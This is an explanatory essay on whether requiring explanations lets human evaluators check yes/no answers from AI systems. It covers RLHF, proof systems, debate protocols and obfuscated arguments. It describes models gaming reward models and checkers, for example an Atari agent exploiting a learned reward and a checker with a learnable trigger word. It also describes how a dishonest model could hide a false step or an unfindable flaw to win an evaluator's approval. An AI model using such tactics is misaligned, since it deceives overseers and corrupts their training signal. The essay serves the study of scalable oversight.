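# Does requiring an explanation make short answers checkable by human evaluators?

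## What is the claim, and why are one-bit answers a problem?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for behaviour that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as a helpful reply or a good summary. The method works best when judging an output correctly takes less skill or effort than producing a correct one. We call this an evaluation advantage.

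In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, built a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. They conceded that yes/no questions are an exception, but said in one sentence that the advantage returns if the user also asks for an explanation. This claim matters because many of the questions people would like to ask a capable AI system have one-bit answers, such as whether a program contains a backdoor or whether a long proof is valid.

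### How human judgements train a model

The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 40 contractors to write examples of good replies, then tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate those examples. Next, the contractors ranked alternative outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make outputs with high predicted scores more probable. This last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the contractors' mistakes could reach the language model through the reward model without anyone checking again.

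Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual mathematics. The reward model assigns each output a number r, and the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two outputs have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will choose either one. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring output to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. If the contractors cannot tell two outputs apart and pick at random, the best fit gives both the same score, and the reinforcement learning stage has no reason to favor either. If they tend to pick the wrong output, the reward model learns to score it higher.

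Human feedback is now only one part of how developers train language models. In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert discusses it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares each answer with a key or runs tests on it. Developers also use comparisons made by other AI models, which cost less than a cent each, while a person's cost a dollar or more. One-bit answers are a problem for any evaluator, human or not, that could not have answered the question alone.

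### Why the method needs an evaluation advantage

A person needs to know how to do a task to train a system by demonstration, but not to judge the system's results. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike said he could not do a backflip but could watch a video of an agent and say whether it had done one. This lets people train a system to do things they cannot do themselves. If they could not judge better answers than their own, their judgements would be no better than the answers they would have given, and the trained system would have no clear way to surpass them.

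Leike and colleagues stated this as their Assumption 2: for many tasks people care about, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." They deliberately left "easier" loosely defined. It could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or something like the formal notions of difficulty in complexity theory. The intuition is still standard. Lambert gives it as one of the core reasons preference data works so well, and Leike defended it at length in a later essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*.

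### Why yes/no questions are an exception

Leike and colleagues (2018) say the assumption can fail for "tasks that have a low-dimensional outcome space", and they give yes/no questions as the example. They do not spell out the reason.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theory paper on AI systems arguing before a judge, uses the textbook definition of a yes/no problem as a function L that takes an input x and returns 1 if the correct answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Suppose someone has a reliable method J for judging proposed answers, so that J(x, a) accepts exactly when a = L(x). They can then answer the question without a model by running J on the answer "yes" and answering yes if J accepts and no if it rejects. So judging whether "yes" is right is as hard as answering the question, apart from the trivial step of turning a rejection into a "no".

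A weaker version of the argument covers other low-bandwidth answers, meaning answers with few possible values. If exactly one of m possible values is right, a reliable judge can find it in at most m − 1 judgements, so producing the answer never has to take more than m − 1 times as much work as judging one. For a multiple-choice question with four options, that ceiling is 3. Leike and colleagues' example of a real evaluation advantage is finding a round trip through a graph that visits every vertex once. With 30 vertices, there can be about 4 × 10^30 candidate trips, while checking one means confirming only 30 links, so the ceiling is too high to matter.

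When someone asks whether a graph has such a round trip, a bare "yes" is one bit and leaves out the trip itself. The trip is a witness, a short piece of data that proves the answer correct and that a checker can verify quickly. *AI safety via debate* (2018) draws the same contrast with complexity classes. A person who answers questions directly corresponds to P, the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and a person who judges answers corresponds to NP, the problems with quickly checkable witnesses. The gain over P comes from the witness, because a judge who receives only the "yes" has to solve the problem to check it.

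The argument above assumes a judge with no information that the answerer lacked, so it doesn't apply when the judge has an answer key. Developers train models on short answers this way all the time, with great success. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) picks out short-answer tests as the ones with highly accurate checkers: GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. Both tests have answer keys. Waiting can also give the judge information that the answerer lacked, since anyone can grade "it will rain tomorrow" the day after. Short answers are therefore a problem on questions where nobody has a key and the answer won't become known soon enough to train on.

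The other objection is right that the judge learns something from the model's "yes" if the model has a good record. But a good record is a reason to trust all the model's answers equally, including the wrong ones, so a judge who approves on that basis adds no information for training to use.

One-bit answers are also hard to avoid in the programme that Leike and colleagues envisaged. For tasks too complex for people to judge unaided, they proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train simpler assistants to help them evaluate the next, more capable system. The slides for a talk, *Scalable agent alignment* (Leike, 2019), use the example of judging a research paper, which they break into smaller items: well written, novel, experiments correct, proofs correct. Short verdicts, mostly "yes", appear beside the items. The slides restate Assumption 2 without the exception, but if an assistant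 reports only that the proofs are correct, the person training it faces the kind of question for which the assumption fails.

### What the remedy leaves open

Leike and colleagues argue that Assumption 2 holds again for yes/no questions "as soon as the user also desires an explanation", because "evaluation of an explanation is typically easier than producing it."

Even if judging an explanation is easier than writing one, it does not follow that judging it will show a trainer whether the answer is right, which is what the trainer needs to know. An editor with no legal training may find it far easier to judge a legal opinion on whether a contract is enforceable than to write one. She can see that the opinion is clear, deals with the obvious objections and cites real cases, but she may still have no idea whether the contract is enforceable. She might have passed an opinion for the opposite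 conclusion just as easily.

More charitably, "explanation" could mean a text that establishes the answer, and evaluating it could mean finding out whether it does. A correct evaluation would then settle the question. But on this reading the sentence makes the much stronger claim that people can typically tell an argument that establishes its conclusion from one that only appears to. The paper offers no separate evidence for that claim. The closest it comes is a comparison with NP, which covers problems where a witness exists and the checker makes no mistakes.

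For an explanation to make a short answer checkable in training, three conditions have to hold:

1. **A checkable explanation exists.** Some right answers may rest on a search or a mass of faint evidence that no evaluator could follow in the time available.
2. **The evaluator can tell good explanations from bad ones.** A valid proof is of little use for training if the evaluator would have accepted a flawed proof of the opposite just as readily.
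3. **Training does not break the link.** An evaluator may do well on the explanations that a model writes today and badly on those it writes after thousands of rounds of reward for winning approval.

None of these requires the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually led the model to its answer. A proof's validity, for example, doesn't depend on how its author found it.

### Completeness, soundness and the value of approval

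The theory of proof systems calls the first two conditions completeness and soundness. A prover gives an answer a to a question x, along with supporting text e, and a weaker party, the verifier, accepts or rejects it. Completeness means that for every correct a, there is some e that leads the verifier to accept. Soundness means that no such e exists for an incorrect a. Neither will hold perfectly with human evaluators, so an answer counts as checkable if both hold at least approximately for a given verifier with a given amount of time.

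Experiments usually measure the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as right. A low false positive rate is a less demanding standard than soundness, because the rate is an average over the explanations that one particular model wrote, whereas soundness covers every text that anyone could write. An evaluator might accept 5% of a model's wrong answers because that 5% share some persuasive feature, and accept nearly all of its wrong answers once the model has learned to include that feature.

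Suppose a model answers yes/no questions and is right 70% of the time. An evaluator who cannot judge the answers approves everything, so 70% of the approved answers are right. Now the model adds explanations, and the evaluator approves 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the evaluator approves 63 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so about 78% of the approved answers are right. If the explanations are instead so convincing that the evaluator approves 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, only about 71% of the approved answers are right. Yet the evaluator approves more right answers than with the less convincing explanations, and might well report finding these more helpful.

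Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. The odds that an approved answer is right equal the odds before judging, here 70 to 30, multiplied by the ratio of the approval rate for right answers to the approval rate for wrong answers.

| Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Ratio | Right among approved | Share of all answers approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 70% | 100% |
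| 90% | 60% | 1.50 | 78% | 81% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 71% | 94% |
| 30% | 20% | 1.50 | 78% | 27% |
| 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 67% | 83% |
| 90% | 11% | 8.2 | 95% | 66% |

A strict evaluator who approves 30% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones ends up with the same share of right answers among those approved as the lenient one who approves 90% and 60%, but rejects most of the right answers. If wrong answers come with more persuasive explanations than right ones, as in the fifth row, approval is evidence that the answer is wrong. To raise the share of right answers from 70% before evaluation to 95% among those approved, the evaluator has to reject about nine in ten wrong answers while accepting nine in ten right ones.

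This arithmetic applies when approvals are used to filter answers. When they are used as rewards in training, the difference between the two rates also matters. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with an error-prone checker. In their model, training improves the system if the checker approves right answers more often than wrong ones, and makes it worse if the checker approves wrong answers more often. If the rates are equal, the system drifts. Their experiments on Python programming tasks, with artificial errors, also showed training switching from helpful to harmful as the difference crossed zero. The size of the difference mainly affected the speed of the change. Taken at face value, this supports the remedy, since training with even the evaluator whose rates are 95% and 90% would eventually succeed.

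The analysis, however, assumes that the checker's errors are random, which would mean that the way a wrong answer is written cannot make it more likely to pass. Plesner and colleagues also found that models can learn from a faulty checker. In their tests on short Python problems, inverting all the test results for a random 20% of prompt batches lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's performance by less than one percentage point on average, although the uncertainty was larger than that. But they found that the overall error rate is not enough to predict what a model will learn, because errors with the same rate can have different structures.

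Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, similarly conclude from a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers that random errors mostly slow learning down, while wrong approvals that a model can learn to trigger make progress stall or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start. In one experiment in the survey, the researchers built an arithmetic checker that wrongly approved answers containing the word "python". The model trained with it got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, accuracy did not collapse in this way.

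These checkers are programs and language models, and people may be harder to trigger, or just harder to trigger in the same way twice. Leike described a similar failure with a learned reward model in the Future of Life Institute interview. In the Atari game *Hero*, an agent learned to aim at a spider from close range and then turn away as it fired. The reward model scored each shot as a likely hit, so the agent could repeat the trick indefinitely. Leike's fix was to keep a person in the loop, who could see that the spider was still alive and give corrective feedback. That fix depends on an evaluation advantage, and someone who cannot tell whether "yes" is the right answer has no such visible evidence and must find the fault in the explanation itself. A model searching for a phrase that wins approval also has far more to vary in a page of explanation than in a bare "yes".

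## Which yes/no answers have proofs that a weak checker can verify?

Some yes/no questions have a checking procedure that no text can cause to accept a wrong answer. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, can identify many of these questions. It also gives reasons to doubt that every question has a short proof. Some answers without a short proof can still be checked if the verifier can question the prover or hear from an opponent.

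### Witnesses for "yes"

Theorists call a yes/no problem a decision problem. An example is whether a whole number n is composite, which means that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. They count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of decision problems that a fast algorithm can answer.

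NP is the class of decision problems for which a fast checker can verify "yes" answers with the help of a short proof, called a witness. Every correct "yes" has a witness that the checker accepts (completeness), and no incorrect "yes" has one (soundness). These guarantees may not hold for "no" answers.

Showing that 8051 is composite by dividing it by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, because its smallest prime factor, 83, is the 23rd prime. Someone given the witness 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. No false witness of this kind exists, because a prime is never the product of two smaller whole numbers.

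*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the bigger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a computer can check a proposed list in moments by looking up 44,850 friendships.

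The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes a logical formula true. Consider

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

The answer is yes, and a witness is x true, y false, z true. A reader can check this by confirming that each bracket contains something true. Fortnow notes that satisfiability, the friendship problem and tens of thousands of others are equivalent, in that a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all.

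### Is finding really harder than checking?

Nobody has proved that such an algorithm doesn't exist. Whether one exists is the P versus NP problem. If P equalled NP, a checker could answer all these questions quickly without a witness, and the theoretical case for an evaluation advantage would lose its main support.

Whether P ≠ NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity published Fortnow's post. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP, but he sees no good way to prove it and doesn't expect a person or a machine to do so in his lifetime. Related problems have been solved, however. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November that VP ≠ VNP. This is an analogue of P ≠ NP for calculations built from addition and multiplication, and theorists had treated it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since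 the late 1970s.

The two companies had also recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectures that satisfiability takes exponentially many steps in the worst case, even when no bracket has more than three parts. The refutation slightly narrows the gap in difficulty between finding a solution and checking one, but doesn't close it. Aaronson then lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and raised it to 96% after the VP result.

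Proving or disproving P = NP might change little in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to run, and that even if P ≠ NP, software could still solve every instance people care about. P and NP classify problems by their hardest inputs of each length, whereas a trainer needs checking to be easier than solving on the questions that come up.

### Why "no" can be harder to prove

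Now add two brackets to the formula:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) and (x or z) and (not x or y).

No assignment makes all five brackets true. One way to prove this is to list all eight assignments and name a false bracket for each. The list doubles with every extra variable, so for a formula with 100 variables it would have more than 10^30 lines.

This formula has a shorter proof. If x is true, the fifth and second brackets force y and z to be true. If x is false, the first and fourth brackets do the same. Either way, the third bracket is false. But nobody has found a kind of proof that stays short for every unsatisfiable formula, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

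The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable witnesses. Satisfiability is in NP, and it is also in coNP only if the two classes are equal. So requiring an explanation may make one answer to a question checkable and leave the other as hard to check as before.

The question of whether a program contains a backdoor is lopsided in the same way. A secret input that unlocks the program is a witness for "yes" that an evaluator can try, while "no" is a claim about every possible input. An evaluator who approves only answers that come with a witness will never approve a correct "no". Approving "no" whenever the model offers no witness is not much better, since a model that is able to produce the secret input can still leave it out.

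### A proof that a number is prime

Some problems, such as "Is n composite?", have witnesses for both answers. A "no" means that none of the smaller numbers above 1 divides n, which makes the question look as lopsided as the backdoor question, but Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate.

The certificate that 97 is prime is the number 5 and the factorisation 96 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3. It relies on Édouard Lucas's theorem that a number n is prime if there is a number a such that a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, but a^((n−1)/q) does not for any prime q that divides n − 1. Here a is 5, and the primes that divide 96 are 2 and 3, so the verifier checks that 5^96 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 97 and that 5^48 and 5^32 do not.

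Repeated squaring gives the remainders in the table without any huge numbers. Each is the square of the previous one, reduced to its remainder after division by 97.

| Power of 5 | Remainder on division by 97 |
| --- | --- |
| 5^1 | 5 |
| 5^2 | 25 |
| 5^4 | 43 |
| 5^8 | 6 |
| 5^16 | 36 |
| 5^32 | 35 |
| 5^64 | 61 |

- 5^96 is 5^64 × 5^32, and 61 × 35 = 2135 = 22 × 97 + 1, so the remainder is 1, as the theorem requires.
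- 5^48 is 5^32 × 5^16, and 35 × 36 = 1260 = 12 × 97 + 96, so the remainder is 96, not 1.
- 5^32 leaves 35, not 1.

When divided by 97, the powers of 5 leave remainders that repeat in a cycle. The length of the cycle divides 96 but not 48 or 32, so it must be 96. The powers of 5 therefore leave 96 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 96. None of these can share a factor greater than 1 with 97, but if 97 were composite, one of them would be such a factor, so 97 is prime.

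The verifier must also know that 2 and 3 are prime. It accepts 2 as prime without proof. For 3, the full certificate includes a smaller certificate that uses a = 2. When divided by 3, 2^2 leaves remainder 1 and 2^1 leaves remainder 2.

A verifier who skips this last step is easy to fool. For example, a dishonest prover could claim that 85 is prime, using a = 4 and falsely offering 84 = 6 × 14 as the prime factorisation. The remainders on division by 85 are 1 for 4^84 and 16 for both 4^14 and 4^6, so every test on the powers succeeds even though 85 = 5 × 17.

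For a number as small as 97, dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 is quicker than checking a Pratt certificate. For a 300-digit prime, trying every number up to the square root would take about 10^150 divisions, while checking the certificate takes at most a few million multiplications.

Computers no longer need a certificate to decide whether a number n is prime, since Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test in 2002. But writing a Pratt certificate requires factoring n − 1, and nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers in general. A prover may therefore know that n is prime but be unable to supply the proof the verifier asked for, because an explanation can be much harder to produce than the answer it supports.

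### How one-bit answers can add up to a witness

A model that gives only one-bit answers can still supply a witness if the questioner chooses the questions well. Suppose it supposedly solves satisfiability problems but outputs only "yes" or "no". For the three-bracket formula above, it outputs "yes", which the questioner can't check. The questioner then sets x to true and asks whether the remaining formula is still satisfiable. The answer is yes, so x stays true. With y also set to true, the answer is no, so y becomes false. With z set to true, the answer is yes, so z stays true. The questioner can now check the assignment x true, y false, z true against the brackets without trusting the model.

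For a formula with n variables, this takes n + 1 questions. If the formula is unsatisfiable and the model falsely answers "yes" to the first question, the questioner will catch the error, because any assignment the later answers produce will fail when checked. A false "no" to the first question goes undetected, because the questioner then has no assignment to check.

The questions have to be about the witness. For example, an evaluator can find 83, a factor of 8051, in at most seven questions by asking whether 8051 has a factor between 2 and some limit, and changing the limit each time. Asking whether other numbers are composite would never reveal the factors of 8051. An evaluator who gets only short answers can therefore learn more from a planned series of questions about one problem than from one verdict on each of many problems.

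### Proof by questioning

A checker can verify some claims by asking questions, even when nobody knows a short written proof of them. For example, two graphs (networks of points and links) are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. That relabelling is itself a proof that they are isomorphic. Showing that two graphs are not isomorphic means showing that every relabelling fails, and nobody knows a kind of short written proof that works for all such pairs. In the 1980s, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a way to check that two graphs are not isomorphic through questions and answers.

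The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random, and shows the result to the prover. The prover says which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell, since the shuffled graph is isomorphic to only one of them. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is right with probability 1/2. A cheating prover passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

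The prover sends only 20 one-bit replies, none of which explains anything. The verifier needs no insight into the graphs and only has to shuffle labels and keep its coin flips secret. Similarly, a blind tasting can convince a host that a guest can tell two wines apart, even if the wines taste the same to the host. But someone who later reads a record of the 20 rounds has little reason to believe it, because the two parties could have agreed on the coin flips in advance.

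In an interactive proof, a fast verifier who may use random choices questions a prover who may have unlimited computing power. The class of problems with interactive proofs is called IP. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and coNP, so a fast verifier who can ask questions can check even the claim that a formula is unsatisfiable.

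The main trick is to turn logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, so "x and y" becomes the product xy. The number of satisfying assignments is the sum of xy over all four combinations of 0 and 1, which is 1. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the number is 2.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as an expression in x. The true expression is x·0 + x·1 = x. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so to support the claim of 2 the prover has to send something else, such as 2x.
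2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 17. The prover's expression gives 34, although the true value is 17.
3. The verifier asks for the expression in y when x is 17. The truth is 17y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 17, and the prover needs 34. So the prover sends 34y.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 5. The prover's expression gives 170. The verifier works out 17 × 5 = 85 and rejects the claim.

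A lying prover goes undetected only if one of the verifier's random numbers falls where the false expression agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks from a million numbers, the chance of this is at most one in a million per round. Longer formulas produce curves, which can also cross in only a few places. An honest prover uses the same method to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, by showing that it has 0 satisfying assignments.

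### Adding an opponent

Irving, Christiano and Amodei reached PSPACE by a different route in *AI safety via debate*. In their game, two debaters take turns making statements, and a polynomial-time judge then picks the winner. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has such a judge for which optimal play over polynomially many turns gives the right answer.

With one statement, the game covers questions in NP, where the answer is yes if Alice can find a witness that the judge accepts. With two, Alice must find a statement that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. The second statement helps with the backdoor question, because Alice can claim that the program is clean and Bob can win by producing an input that unlocks it. If Bob is certain to find such an input whenever one exists, his failure to find one shows that the program is clean. Further turns extend this pattern of claim and reply.

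One of the paper's examples is counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26 and has to divide that total between the two halves of the range. She says 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, where there are 10. Bob points to the upper half. Alice must now divide the 11, so one of her two new figures has to be wrong. Bob keeps pointing to the false figure as the range shrinks to 76–100, then 89–100, then 89–94, then 89–91, until Alice is left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge notices that 91 = 7 × 13, and Bob wins. If Alice had told the truth at the start, every figure Bob could have challenged would have been correct.

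The judge does some addition and checks one number, however long the range is. For all numbers up to 2^100, the debate needs about 100 rounds, while the best algorithm the three researchers knew of would take around 2^50 steps to find the total.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation and Bob names a wrong step. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and 3 more to check it. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

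These proofs assume an exact question, a judge who follows the rules without error, and debaters with unlimited computing power. Without that power, Bob may know that Alice's total is wrong but lose the debate because he can't work out which half contains the error.

### Limiting the honest prover's work

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols in which the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. It can win with a polynomial amount of work even if the dishonest debater can compute without limit. The paper also changed the subject of the debate from a purely mathematical question to what a set of instructions would produce if someone carried them out and consulted human judgement wherever the instructions called for it.

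This change rules out the classical theorems. Human judgement enters the model as a black box, which anyone can consult but nobody can write down as a formula. The proof of IP = PSPACE needs a formula because the verifier has to evaluate it at points such as x = 17. A person can say whether a study is flawed, but their verdict is undefined when "flawed" has the value 17. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE is false when black boxes are allowed, and so is the PCP theorem, under which a verifier can test a suitably encoded proof by reading three random bits of it. The debate theorem still holds because the judge only checks ordinary steps.

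In the simplest doubly-efficient protocol, debater A writes out all T steps of the computation, debater B picks one it claims is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The judge and the debaters can also question separate copies of a debater that haven't seen the rest of the exchange, which makes it harder for a dishonest debater to give consistent answers. The honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, little more than the work of doing the computation. The number of human judgements stays constant, however long the computation is.

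Another protocol allows for disagreement among human raters. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. When A leaves out a study, it must state the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say 3/4. If B objects, human raters judge that study alone. A wins if close to three-quarters of them call it flawed, and B wins otherwise.

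This protocol needs the final answer to be stable, meaning that if the probability of each human verdict shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times as much. The number of human verdicts grows with K² but not with the length of the review. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge would still collect about 20 million human verdicts on the disputed step. Those constants are probably loose, and the version that the researchers checked in the proof language Lean uses different ones, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of verdicts grows than for estimating how many would be needed in practice.

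The protocol guarantees only that the right side wins with probability at least 3/5. Taking the majority verdict of 101 runs raises this guarantee to about 98%, if the runs are independent.

If the model must also come up with the plan for the review, the plan and its justification act as the witness. The honest debater's work is then polynomial only if it already has both, so the theorem leaves out the work of finding a good explanation. The theorem also applies only when a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument. The researchers note that a dishonest debater may be able to write an argument whose flaw an honest debater can't find in any reasonable time.

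### Putting a person in the verifier's place

The results carry over best to people when checking is mechanical. Anyone with a calculator can multiply 83 by 97, and anyone can type in an input and see whether a program unlocks. In these cases a person can be a sound verifier of an answer they could never have found.

Most questions people ask a model aren't exact, however, and even mathematical questions take work to make exact. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about mistakes in translating a theorem into it, which could result in Lean verifying a proof of the wrong statement. A question such as whether a contract is fair has no agreed formal version.

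Human error is a more serious problem than inexactness. Doubly-efficient debate defines the right answer as the one that the instructions and the human verdicts lead to. If most people would misjudge some step, the protocol returns the answer that follows from their misjudgement, and asking more people only makes that outcome more certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues identify judges who are wrong on some subset of questions as an open problem.

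Who chooses the step can matter more than the size of that subset. Suppose a person would misjudge 1% of the steps in a 10,000-step argument. If the disputed step were chosen at random, the person would judge it correctly 99% of the time. But a dishonest debater decides where to put the false step, and can choose any of the 100 places where the person wouldn't notice it.

*AI safety via debate* presents its complexity results only as analogies, and raises a similar worry that people may judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Its authors think that above some level of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by the debaters' skill, but they leave the question of whether people reach that level to experiments.

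Debate also goes further than the remedy Leike and colleagues proposed, in which one model gives an answer and explains it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) returned to a single prover, partly because debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. Other researchers had already proved that no single-prover method can work for every computation that relies on a black box. If the result depends on all the black box's answers, an efficient verifier can't check them all.

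Chen and colleagues looked at computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the human judgements change. For these, a verifier can question the prover and spot-check some of the judgements. In their most efficient protocol, which is secure against provers limited to polynomial time, the number of checks is inversely proportional to that share. If the result can withstand changes to 1% of the judgements, the verifier needs on the order of 100 checks, whether the computation used ten thousand judgements or ten million. They argue that this condition is natural when people are the judges, because a result that a few human errors could overturn wouldn't mean much.

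That is reasonable for a question like whether most of a literature supports a claim. It doesn't fit a question that a single fault can decide, such as whether a program has a backdoor or a long proof is valid. If one passage in a thousand is bad, an evaluator who checks 100 at random will miss it nine times out of ten. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority view. That would protect the evaluator against stray misjudgements of a passage, but it wouldn't help much here, because the bad passage would still account for only a thousandth of the judgements. An honest opponent who had found the bad passage could point the evaluator to it.

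## What if the right answer has no explanation a person can follow?

The methods described so far work only if someone can break the case for a right answer into steps that a person can check. People who are good at something often can't do this. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) distinguishes knowing something through step-by-step reasoning from knowing it by generalising from data. An expert who has seen thousands of cases may be justified in being 90% sure of an answer but unable to write, in any reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson who checked every step. Language models learn largely by generalising from data, so they may often be in the expert's position. A model might then have no argument to offer, or only one too long to inspect.

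### Arguments with a fault that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems. They chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be too hard for them. The debater defending the wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that the other debater had no way to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

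They give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that seems about 50% likely to be true. The debater then makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. (Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false.) The honest debater knows that one is wrong but can only guess which. The dishonest debater can split each claim again in the same way, which gives four claims and then eight, with only one false each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each has about a 99.9% chance of being true.

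An evaluator who checks 100 of these claims at random will miss the false one 90% of the time, as with the one bad passage in a thousand. An honest argument of the same length will always pass. Suppose again that a model is right 70% of the time, and that the argument for each wrong answer contains one such false claim. If the evaluator approves every answer whose argument passes the check, only 72% of the approved answers will be right.

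Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes from a public factoring challenge, to illustrate the problem. A debater can know that a number is composite without knowing any of its factors. If an odd number n is prime, 2^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For n = 91, 2^12 = 4096 = 45 × 91 + 1, so 2^84, which is (2^12)^7, also leaves remainder 1, and 2^90 leaves remainder 2^6 = 64. This shows that 91 is composite without finding its factors, 7 and 13.

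Suppose a dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 is prime. In a slightly simplified version of the example, the debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. One of these claims is false. An honest debater who could reliably tell which one could find a factor by halving the range about 1,024 times. Without a fast way to factor, the honest debater can say only that one of the claims must be wrong.

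The honest debater can present the quick test for compositeness and a proof that it works. But the dishonest debater can again say that some step of the proof is wrong, without knowing which.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to succeed. The honest debater could probably convince a judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring, so anyone who thought the proof was wrong should be able to point to the mistake. They were more worried about the physics arguments, where the honest and dishonest versions looked alike. One honest argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any of its basic claims was whether it was roughly 100% or 96% likely, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

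As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they studied, though they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. If they are right, debate can do much less than the PSPACE theorem suggests. The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. If debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano think a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use random choices. The judge could then get as much from a complete written proof as from a debate.

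### Answers with no argument at all

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu raised a related worry in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to tell people what it knows when they can't check it. As Leike recounts in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, they imagined an AI system that predicts biological processes in great detail but can't explain them to people. It could design a drug by predicting the drug's effects on the body. Even with equally capable AI assistants, people couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without running trials, and the trials would miss side effects that take many years to appear.

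Leike responded to both problems in the same 2022 essay. He thought people could easily handle the primality example, because a model can explain how the quick tests work and people can accept a test's result as sufficient evidence. The calculation with 91 supports this, because it takes only a few lines and a reader who accepts the rule about remainders doesn't need to search for factors.

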